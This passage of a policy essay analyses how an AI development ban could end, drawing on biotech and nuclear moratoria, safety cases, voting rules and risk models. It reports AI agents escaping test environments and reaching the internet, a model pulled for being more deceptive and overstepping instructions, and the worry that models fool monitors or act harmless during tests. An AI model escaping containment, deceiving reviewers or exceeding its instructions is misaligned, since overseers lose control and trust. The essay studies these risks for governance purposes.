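In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, researchers agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into formal rules in June 1976.

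Research helped make those rules possible. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues bred a strain of bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do much less harm. After the rules took effect, other scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory and found that the bacteria hardly ever infected mice. The government relaxed the rules as such evidence accumulated. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a ban that safety research ended, although the original halt was voluntary and short.

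Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such gain-of-function research. The pause lasted a year, during which governments reviewed their safety rules. The researchers continued to study how easily natural strains spread, but no experiment settled whether making more contagious strains was worth the risk.

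The dispute soon returned. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. Advisers commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals, although scientists still disagreed about how dangerous the research was.

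In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his administration had written a stricter policy. Officials had 120 days to write it and missed the deadline. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies, reportedly including work on tuberculosis. A pause that ends only when officials complete an administrative task can therefore continue for as long as they fail to complete it, and a broad definition can stop research that few people had worried about. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end through a similar administrative process.

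Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became permanent, but it collapsed before a permanent ban was agreed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty, but they had not agreed on inspections. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed testing in September 1961. Within two months it exploded the most powerful bomb in history. The United States soon restarted underground tests but was not ready to begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

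The moratorium did not restrict research on detection, and the American government greatly expanded its work on telling underground explosions from earthquakes. Better detection made a durable ban possible. In 1963, the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect violations from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

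**Human germline editing.** In December 2015, an international summit declared that nobody should start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo until safety problems had been solved and there was broad public agreement. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same conditions, and nobody has a clear duty to judge whether the public agrees. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

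Some countries let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory if they don't start a pregnancy. A 2020 study found that the editing could make an embryo lose a whole chromosome, which gave governments a better reason to keep the ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. But since late 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering a clinical trial. A company that solved the safety problems could not submit its evidence to the agency, so the US ban could easily last longer than its scientific justification.

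### How AI differs from these cases

Curtiss could test weakened bacteria without releasing a dangerous microbe, and seismologists could improve their instruments without a nuclear war. Alignment researchers can also learn from small or deliberately faulty models. But unlike the bacteria scientists studied in 1976, a more capable system might recognise the test and deceive researchers by acting harmlessly until the ban ended.

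Much more money is also at stake in AI than there was in early genetic engineering. In 1974, hardly any companies depended on recombinant DNA, and a few public agencies paid for much of the work, so they could enforce safety rules by withholding grants. Private investors fund most frontier AI. A company can lose its lead by missing a month of work, and a rival can benefit from a stolen model immediately. These pressures make an AI ban more likely to collapse early than most of the biological moratoria were.

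AI training would also be harder for governments to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A very large data centre uses enough electricity to attract attention, but a small training run looks like ordinary computing. An AI ban therefore needs inspectors before it starts, whereas the countries that stopped nuclear testing in 1958 could detect most large explosions from a distance.

After several years, the main risk could change from the ban ending too early to the ban lasting too long. At first, AI companies and their investors would press governments to end it. If the companies closed their research divisions and their staff found other careers, much of that pressure would disappear, while officials and businesses that had adapted to the ban would prefer to keep it. Safety researchers might then be almost the only people with both the knowledge and a reason to ask for a change.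 Their funding should not depend on the officials who enforce the ban, and they should have a right to submit evidence to the treaty's governing body and receive a public answer by a fixed date.

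## Deciding when to lift the ban

People who decide whether to lift a ban can make two mistakes. They can let development resume before anyone knows how to control stronger AI, or they can keep the ban in place after the safety project has succeeded. The first mistake could be irreversible. The second deprives people of the benefits of AI and gives the agreement more time to collapse.

### How much proof to ask for

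Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the project's alignment methods will work on the next generation of AI, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of methods that work and 10 per cent of methods that don't. After an approval, there is still a 21 per cent chance that the methods will fail, because failure was more likely than success before the review. To get that chance below 1 per cent, reviewers would have to approve fewer than one in 250 of the methods that fail.

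Stricter reviewers also reject more methods that work. If they approved only half of these methods and met every three years, a working method would wait an extra three years on average. That delay does little harm if the ban is secure, but Lifland's five-year estimate implies that the deal has about a 9 per cent chance of declining each year.

Suppose a careful restart today carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the race that would follow the agreement's collapse carries a 50 per cent risk. If the agreement has a 9 per cent chance of collapsing each year, waiting another year reduces the total risk only if research cuts the risk of a restart from 5 per cent to about half a per cent. If the chance of collapse is 1 per cent, cutting the risk of a restart to 4.5 per cent is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why governments that want a strict test for lifting the ban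 also need an agreement that is likely to last.

The rules should also limit repeat applications. A bad application with a 10 per cent chance of approval at each review has a better than even chance of being approved within seven attempts. Applicants should have to bring new evidence each time, and reviewers should see every earlier refusal.

### Deadlock and voting rules

Whether a veto can prolong a ban or end it depends on whether the ban continues or expires when members disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues until members vote to end it, so either the United States or China could keep it in place. Adding an expiry date without changing the voting rule would let either government end the halt by refusing to renew it.

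The number of votes matters too. The table assumes that each member of a governing body approves 80 per cent of sound cases and 10 per cent of unsound ones, and that members make mistakes independently.

| Votes needed | Sound cases approved | Unsound cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.05% |
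| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring three votes out of five does better on both counts than giving each of two members a veto. But real members would not err independently. If they all read the same report, and a model has deceived the people who wrote it, extra votes add almost no protection. Members need separate teams of experts who run their own tests. The table also does not account for the risk that members will vote against a sound case for political reasons, and that risk is the main argument against requiring unanimity.

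### Four tests for lifting

| Test | Who could block lifting | What would satisfy it | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support | A minority of scientists, or the public | Surveys of experts, and polls or votes | Choosing the experts or the wording of the question |
| A safety case for each step | The reviewers | Evidence about one proposed system | Tuning a model to pass the tests, or redefining the step |
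| A fixed expiry date | Nobody, unless members can extend the ban | The date arrives | Stockpiling chips and algorithms until then |
| A governing body's judgement | Any member with a veto | Whatever persuades the members | Trading votes for unrelated concessions |

The Statement on Superintelligence uses the first test. Experts can agree on procedures fairly easily. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts would find it much harder to agree that a particular system is safe. If consensus meant 90 per cent and 11 per cent of the field opposed superintelligence on principle, no evidence could satisfy the test. Companies that employed most of the experts would also have a financial interest in the answer.

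Polling on the public's half of the test mostly concerns whether to start a ban. In the poll released with the Statement, a majority opposed creating superintelligence "at least until it is proven safe and controllable", in the Center for AI Safety's wording. That wording groups people who would never allow superintelligence with people who would welcome it once it was proven safe. The poll is good evidence of support for a halt, but it doesn't show how many people would vote to end one.

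A poll about lifting the ban should describe a real decision. Pollsters could ask: "Independent reviewers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that this system would cause a catastrophe. Should the government allow the safety project to train it?" People may answer differently if told of a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so officials should settle the wording before the ban begins and try both versions. A treaty would also need some measure of opinion outside the United States. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study the evidence for several weeks, would be slower than polls but much better informed.

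OpenAI similarly thinks the decision to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

An expiry date would end the ban without requiring any evidence of safety, so a fixed date is better used to trigger a compulsory review. A governing body can weigh any evidence, but it can also keep finding reasons not to lift the ban. MIRI's *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a long moratorium partly to give society time to adapt to lost jobs and new weapons. If the body may refuse because society isn't ready, the treaty should define readiness, since society will always have some unsolved problem.

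OpenAI proposed a version of the step-by-step test on 30 November. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each agreed threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI did not specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

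OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so stronger models generally score lower. The result depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without appearing to cross a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from tests on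 its internal code.

### What a safety case for resuming would have to show

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development too, so a developer would have to explain why a system was safe enough to train. Under a ban, that explanation would have to cover a system that nobody had built yet. It would have to do the following:

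1. Specify the proposed system, including its design, its training data, its compute and the highest level of ability the developer expects.
2. Predict what the system will be able to do, and show how accurate the same forecasting method was for earlier models.
3. Show that the alignment methods worked on models the researchers had not used to develop them, including models with deliberately hidden goals, and estimate how much weaker the methods will be on the new system.
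4. Assume that alignment fails anyway, and show that the system could not escape. Teams using the strongest existing models should have tried to break out of the same computers.
5. Show that monitors would notice dangerous behaviour and that staff could stop it before it did serious harm.
6. Show that thieves could not take the model and that the developer could shut down every copy.
7. Explain how approval would affect everyone else, including how much sooner a covert project could build something dangerous.
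8. List the remaining risks and publish the strongest objections from people who worked on the case.

OpenAI's monitoring rules show why the fifth step needs exact times. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A safety case that relied on this arrangement would have to show that the model could do nothing irreversible in an hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the monitored models, which gives some idea of the safety tax.

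The steps also have to be assessed together, because a failure in one can make a failure in another more likely. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment fails, a 5 per cent chance that a misaligned model then escapes, and a 10 per cent chance that monitors miss the escape. If these failures are independent, the combined risk is 0.1 per cent. But a model capable enough to escape is probably also good at fooling monitors. If it fooled them half the time, the combined risk would be 0.5 per cent.

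### OpenAI's guidelines and the regulators' problem

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, released on 28 September, OpenAI says developers should complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

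The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that cover RL training but not deployment. Developers would set blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests, and would store records of agents' activity where no one can alter them. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so training would not teach the model to hide its intentions in that reasoning.

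In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would approve a run. Because all three are managers at a similar level, he would let board members and technical staff block it too. He wants developers to treat a model's attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if they stop it. He thinks full compliance would be a huge improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

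Some supporters of a full halt object that nobody knows how to write regulations that separate good safety cases from bad ones. They raise this objection against Plan A, which depends on many such judgements. It also applies to any ban that ends on the basis of evidence, because lifting the ban requires at least one judgement of this kind.

Planting known faults in practice cases would expose incompetent reviewers but could not establish that the others were good enough. A team that caught all of 20 planted faults might still miss about 14 per cent of such faults, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that it missed fewer than one in 250, it would have to catch all of about 750. Even then, the test would cover only faults that people already knew how to make.

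So the objection is largely right about a single decision to build superintelligence. It is weaker against small steps, because reviewers can compare their predictions with what happens, and containment limits the damage if the predictions are wrong. A model that hid its faults would still give reviewers false confidence, so the success of one step should never be the only reason to take the next.

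### What happened when AI companies paused

In August 2026, OpenAI announced it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In July, its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold longer, while smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

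Before restarting the large run, OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", but its announcement set no measurable standard. OpenAI made the decision itself and restarted the run on 28 August, as reported in its September post *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, many Astra experiments had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure computers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which is a sensible rule for a ban too.

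About three weeks after the restart, OpenAI stopped again, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and concluded that agents had no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a low standard, because the agents that matter most would work hard to escape.

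The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

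OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access. It will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or deployment. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee it. This is more structure than OpenAI described in August, but the judgement remains within the organisation.

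In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. This shows that a failed alignment test can stop a product's release, though OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL training environments for several weeks. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic decided on the delay independently of any security incidents, so it is weak evidence of how the company responds to signs of danger.

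### Why a treaty would be harder

These companies mostly paused to fix security problems that engineers could find and repair within weeks. A safety project would have to decide whether a future system might deceive everyone, and that work has no obvious end point. The pauses were also far too short to show whether researchers move into other work, voters lose interest or a government cheats.

Each company could restart without anyone else's permission. Alaga and Schuett consider leaving that decision to each developer, to the developers together, to a shared auditor or to a regulator. They prefer an auditor or regulator to a purely voluntary scheme, because companies can choose or run their own tests so that their models score below the danger threshold. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails, which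 would take the decision to restart away from OpenAI.

Letting an outside judge decide when to lift the ban creates a different problem, because a country that is behind might refuse to lift it in order to catch up. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that has fallen behind might try to trigger a pause for the same reason. Voluntary pauses can't show how often countries would use a veto this way, because no participant could stop a rival from resuming its research.

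OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. That is a reason to expect voluntary pauses to stay short, but it doesn't show that companies would accept a long pause if their rivals had to stop too.

### A sample lifting clause

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming might need to be higher than for pausing, so that a model would have to pass more demanding and more varied tests than the ones it had failed. The clause below applies this idea by making a system easy to stop and harder to restart. It also keeps what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI on demand. The numbers in the clause are illustrative.

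1. The ban has no expiry date. If the commission misses a deadline, the ban continues.
2. The safety project may apply to train one system at a time, and each application must include a safety case. The system may use no more than three times the effective compute of the last approved system, counting any savings from better algorithms.
3. Three independent teams test the case. One of them has the job of arguing against it. Every team must first pass a test with planted faults, and all three publish their findings apart from details that would help someone build dangerous AI.
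4. Five commissioners decide within six months, and four must agree. The United States and China each appoint one and choose the other three together. Either government may delay an approval once, for up to a year, if it publishes its reasons.
5. If the commission refuses or misses the deadline, it must publish what evidence is missing and pay for research to obtain it. The project may apply again when it has new evidence.
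6. Before the first system that could exceed top human experts in most fields, citizens' assemblies in every member country hear the case for and against. A majority of the assemblies must support going ahead, including those in the United States and China.
7. The project runs each new system in a secure site for at least a year before it applies for the next step. Nobody may release the system's weights during that year.
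8. Any one of the three review teams can stop a system immediately. Restarting it takes a new safety case and four votes.
9. If a system causes serious harm, deceives its reviewers or escapes its site, the limits return to the last level that passed a full year without such a failure. The project shuts down the newer system and locks away its weights.
10. Governments keep the chip register, the inspectors and the equipment for shutting down data centres for at least twenty years after they lift the last limit.

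A project starting from a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need six approved steps to exceed the largest training runs of late 2025. With a year of observation after each step, that would take at least six years. If reviewers found that a smaller increase had produced an unexpected jump in ability, the commission could shrink or refuse the next step.

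## Judging whether a given ban is better than none

A ban that reaches a vote will probably lack a lifting clause this careful. Negotiators trade provisions away, and funding for safety research or a limit on new chips would be easy to drop. People who support a ban in principle then have to decide whether to vote for what remains. Even if it delayed advanced AI research, a badly designed ban could leave the world in more danger than no ban would.

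### How a ban could backfire

The forum post *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* (2025) criticises the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). The post argues that anyone who puts the chance of an existential disaster from AI between 10 and 90 per cent should worry that a ban could increase it. People who think such a disaster is almost certain may feel they have little to lose if a ban fails.

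A ban could stop the leading companies without preventing superintelligence, which might instead be built in a secret laboratory run by people willing to break the law. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) estimates how fast such a laboratory might catch up. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, though AI systems that do AI research could speed them up again.

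A ban also takes time to pass, and companies that see one coming may race to finish before it takes effect. If the law forbids publishing AI research, it could slow safety research too. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* points out that a secret laboratory might then build superintelligence without knowing the latest safety methods.

A defender of the moratorium answered these points in the comments, arguing that a ban would make secret projects less likely by making chips harder to get, although a badly designed ban might make any secret project that did exist more likely to win. Companies that feared a ban would behave much like companies that feared losing to a competitor, and if they were going to be reckless, it would be safer early, with weaker systems. They might also tighten their own rules to show that a ban was unnecessary. Governments already run large classified programmes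 in many fields, and alignment researchers could work in one.

The first two replies are reasonable. The third is weaker, given how much strict secrecy would cost a safety project.

The defender also suggested that whether a ban backfires depends mostly on two facts about AI.

| | Superintelligence takes few resources to build | Superintelligence takes many resources to build |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is very unlikely | The ban backfires, because people lose the benefits of AI for nothing | The ban probably does little harm, but nobody needed it |
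| Catastrophe is very likely | The ban backfires, because the people who still build AI are the secretive and power-seeking ones | The ban plausibly works |

The critic replied that superintelligence is probably fairly easy to build and that the danger is moderate, and doubted that a ban would reduce the risk. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much compute a dangerous system needs, which neither could know.

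### Two pauses with almost the same rules

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a pause he would welcome and one he would oppose. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) says that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately stop improving general AI capabilities, building the most useful chips and developing better algorithms. The pause would end once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before the next dangerous step. He thinks this cycle could last for decades.

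Karnofsky doubts that campaigning for a pause would produce anything so complete, and compares two more likely results. In one, Congress bans training runs larger than those behind the best existing models. The law has broad public support and is implicitly meant to stay in force until scientists have a convincing way to put a limit on the risk. He thinks this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, no progress on an international agreement, and no limits on chips or algorithms.

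In the other case, a president imposes the pause by executive orders that the next administration will probably cancel. Enforcement is patchy, and chips and algorithms keep improving. Karnofsky thinks this kind of pause would be bad.

The two pauses restrict almost the same things but differ mainly in their likely length, their support, and whether they have a purpose that could end them. Karnofsky hopes a law would show other countries how serious the danger is, which would help with both enforcement and safety work. He has "very low confidence" in his view of the first pause and calls his view of the second a guess. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

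He worries most about how a weak temporary ban would end. Companies might find new ways to improve AI that the law didn't cover, regulators might accept attractive but inadequate safeguards, or the public might decide that the ban's supporters had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster than without a ban, because of the overhang, and the international race could be more intense. He also worries about rules with so many loopholes that they work as an honour system, because people who take the risks seriously would then leave AI development to people who don't.

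A reader of the essay objected that a hardware freeze lasting more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, so the public would not support it. Another reader replied that the damage might be much smaller if the freeze also had those companies develop new monitoring technology. If the first reader is right, limits on chips would make the ban's collapse less dangerous but would also give a powerful industry a reason to cause it.

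### The case for restraint and what it costs

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, supports building the means to slow AI down. He argues that at some stage of AI development, safety research may need more time than a race allows. If nobody can slow down at that point, humanity could permanently lose control of AI or die out. Opponents of restraint who admit that this could happen have no plan for it.

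He also argues, against the common view, that a country would not always gain by breaking a deal. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that left a working deal would therefore raise its own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and might reasonably prefer to stay for as long as its rival did. A government that didn't believe in the danger would not have this reason to stay.

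Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes it doesn't make. No neutral body exists to do this between the United States and China. Governments might therefore merge AI development into one project, or one country might use military dominance to force the others to stop.

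Democracies could also lose their lead over authoritarian states through restraint. Forethought worries about this with Plan A, which would let China nearly catch up in compute and fully catch up in algorithms. If the deal then broke down and a race began, China might win it. Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. Carlsmith adds that a clumsy attempt at restraint could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

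Carlsmith thinks a ban should include a way to approve further development, partly because he doubts that a complete halt could last for decades. He sees a serious difficulty in having countries review each other's safety cases, because a case may contain a country's most valuable technical secrets, and American officials would assume that Chinese reviewers would pass them on. Leaked algorithms would also help covert projects, so each approval could shorten the time the ban remained effective. The countries could share everything, but the leading country would then have to give up its advantage. Carlsmith suggests that AI tools might one day help reviewers verify a case without exposing its secrets.

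Carlsmith thinks that limits on compute could work for at least a few years if many countries took part, and that those first years would be the most valuable for alignment research. He disagrees with campaigners who think safety researchers should give up technical work to push for a ban.

### How much a well-run slowdown might add

The Plan A contributor who put the risk from covert projects at around 20 per cent has also estimated the chance of a "great future" under three policies. The estimate is 95 per cent for a well-executed ten-year Plan A. It falls to 50 per cent for a ten-year slowdown that harshly caps everybody's compute and doesn't exempt safety research, because officials can't tell it from capabilities research. The estimate for no slowdown is 20 per cent.

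By these estimates, running a slowdown well adds 45 percentage points, and having a crude slowdown instead of none adds 30. The contributor thinks a crude slowdown is probably still better than nothing, but warns that it could waste the political will for a pause, use up a leading country's advantage and leave more chips in the world for the race that follows.

The 95 per cent figure leaves out much of the danger because it applies only if the plan survives for ten years and is well executed. The same contributor accepts a roughly 50 per cent risk that the plan breaks down. If the chance of a great future after a breakdown is 20 per cent, the overall figure for Plan A would be about 58 per cent, halfway between 95 and 20. The same adjustment would reduce the figure for the crude slowdown to 35 per cent.

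Even if a breakdown left no chance of a great future, the crude slowdown would still give a 25 per cent chance of one overall, slightly better than no slowdown. But this comparison depends on how likely a great future seems without a slowdown. Someone who put that chance at 60 per cent would reject the crude version even if it were certain to last.

### A break-even test for a ban

A simple model shows how much depends on the safety project. None of these writers proposed the model, and its inputs are only illustrative.

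Suppose the safety project finishes at a constant yearly rate *s*, and the ban collapses at a constant yearly rate *h*. The chance that the project finishes before the ban collapses is:

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

A 50 per cent chance of collapse within ten years gives *h* = (ln 2)/10, or about 0.069. A project that would take 20 years on average, if uninterrupted, has *s* = 1/20 = 0.05. Its chance of finishing before the collapse is therefore 0.05/0.119, or 42 per cent.

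Three more quantities describe what happens to the world:

- *N* is the chance of a good outcome with no ban.
- *C* is the chance of a good outcome after the ban collapses.
- *E* is the chance of a good outcome after a proper exit, in which the project finishes and governments lift the ban on the strength of its work.

With the ban, the overall chance of a good outcome is *pE* + (1 − *p*)*C*. If *C* is lower than *N* and *E* is higher, the ban is better than none when:

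*p* > (*N* − *C*) / (*E* − *C*)

A pessimist might put the chance of a good outcome at 20 per cent with no ban, 10 per cent after a collapse and 95 per cent after a proper exit. The ban is then worth having if the project has at least a 12 per cent chance of finishing before the ban collapses. An optimist who put the same three chances at 90, 60 and 97 per cent would need the project to have an 81 per cent chance.

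| Policy | Chance that the project finishes first | Good outcome, by the pessimist's figures | Good outcome, by the optimist's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | | 20% | 90% |
| Ban with a project averaging 5 years | 74% | 73% | 87% |
| Ban with a project averaging 20 years | 42% | 46% | 76% |
| Ban with a project averaging 50 years | 22% | 29% | 68% |
| Ban with no project | 0% | 10% | 60% |

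The pessimist should support a ban with any of these projects and oppose a ban without one, while the optimist should oppose all of these bans. Even if they agree about how fast the project would work and how long the ban would last, they can disagree about whether to pass it, because the pessimist risks 10 percentage points to gain 75, whereas the optimist risks 30 to gain 7.

Rearranging the condition gives the longest average project that still makes the ban worthwhile:

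longest project = (*E* − *N*) / [*h* × (*N* − *C*)]

This is about 108 years for the pessimist and 3.4 years for the optimist. A designer who wants the optimist's vote can try to make the ban last longer. If the ban's chance of collapsing within ten years were about 10 per cent instead of 50, the optimist could accept a project averaging 23 years.

The designer could also make a collapse less harmful, for instance by freezing the number of chips so that any later race would be slower. If that raised the optimist's estimate of the chance of a good outcome after a collapse from 60 to 85 per cent, a project averaging 20 years would be barely acceptable, even if the risk of collapse were unchanged.

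The formula for *p* also shows that making a ban stricter can be pointless. Suppose tighter secrecy halved the yearly risk of collapse but made the safety project take twice as long. The project's chance of finishing before a collapse would stay the same, and the world would wait twice as long on average for the result.

### When a ban without a project could still help

With no project, *p* is zero and the outcome depends entirely on what happens after the ban collapses. Such a ban is still better than none if *C* is higher than *N*.

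A ban could leave the world better off even after it ended. Governments might still have their chip registers and trained inspectors, which would make the next agreement easier. Fewer chips might exist than if companies had kept building, so the race would be slower. Researchers outside any official project might have learned a lot from existing models. Public opinion could also have changed, and companies might resume AI development more cautiously than before.

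If the pessimist thought these effects would raise the chance of a good outcome after a collapse to 25 per cent, a ban with no project would add five points to the 20 per cent expected without a ban. So people who want to ban first and plan later are right that a ban can be worth passing without an exit plan. But with the same figures, adding a project that averages 20 years would raise the chance to 54 per cent, so most of the possible gain comes from the project.

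The argument is much weaker for a ban that limits only large training runs, because the overhang would probably push *C* below *N*.

### What the model leaves out

**Changing rates.** A constant rate gives a slow project some chance of early success, which is unrealistic if the work has to follow a fixed sequence. A project that needed exactly 20 years would have a 25 per cent chance of finishing before the ban collapsed, compared with 42 per cent for one that took 20 years on average. A project that needed exactly 50 years would have only a 3 per cent chance, too low even for the pessimist. But an agreement that survives its first few years may become more stable, as Lifland's estimates imply, which would help slower projects.

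**The risks of delay.** Carlsmith assumes that each year people have a 0.75 per cent chance of dying and humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, waiting another year to build it is worthwhile if that reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get.

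In the model, if the project would take 20 years on average, the ban would last an average of about eight years before the project finished or the ban collapsed. At Carlsmith's rates, those eight years would add about 0.8 percentage points of existential risk, which is small compared with the 26 points the pessimist gains. About 500 million people would also die in that time, some of whom superintelligence might have saved. Carlsmith therefore warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement before a ban can end.

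In the model, a project is useless unless it is finished, but a project that publishes its methods as it goes can make the world safer even if the ban collapses halfway. Governments can also improve a bad agreement. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks it would help even if governments carried it out partially or badly, because poor versions could develop into better ones (quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full halt.

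**The chance of a better ban later.** A government that rejects a ban today could still pass a better one in two years. If a better ban is likely, *N* is higher than it looks, and a bad ban that discredits the whole idea does more harm. But governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, so a legislator who rejects a flawed ban in the hope of a better one needs some reason to think there will be time. *The Closing Window* (2026), by MIRI's governance researchers, examines the events and technical changes that could cause this loss. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI advises against starting with smaller steps that only keep the option of a halt open, because it isn't confident that the situation will get much clearer before it is too late.

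A rush to do advanced AI research before an expected ban can cause harm even if the ban never passes. The model begins on the day the ban takes effect, so anyone using it needs to add this risk separately.

*N* depends on what counts as a good outcome. One commenter on *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* put the chance of literal extinction at 10 to 30 per cent, and the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives with only a small part of the future it could have had, at 90 to 95 per cent. This person's *N* is 70 to 90 per cent if survival alone counts as a good outcome, but 5 to 10 per cent if people must also keep control of their future. The same person could therefore be the optimist or the pessimist in the table, depending on the definition.

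### A checklist for a draft ban

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but legislators can compare two drafts by working out which of them each draft would change. They should test a draft with both optimistic and pessimistic estimates, and be suspicious of a ban that looks good only if everything goes as planned.

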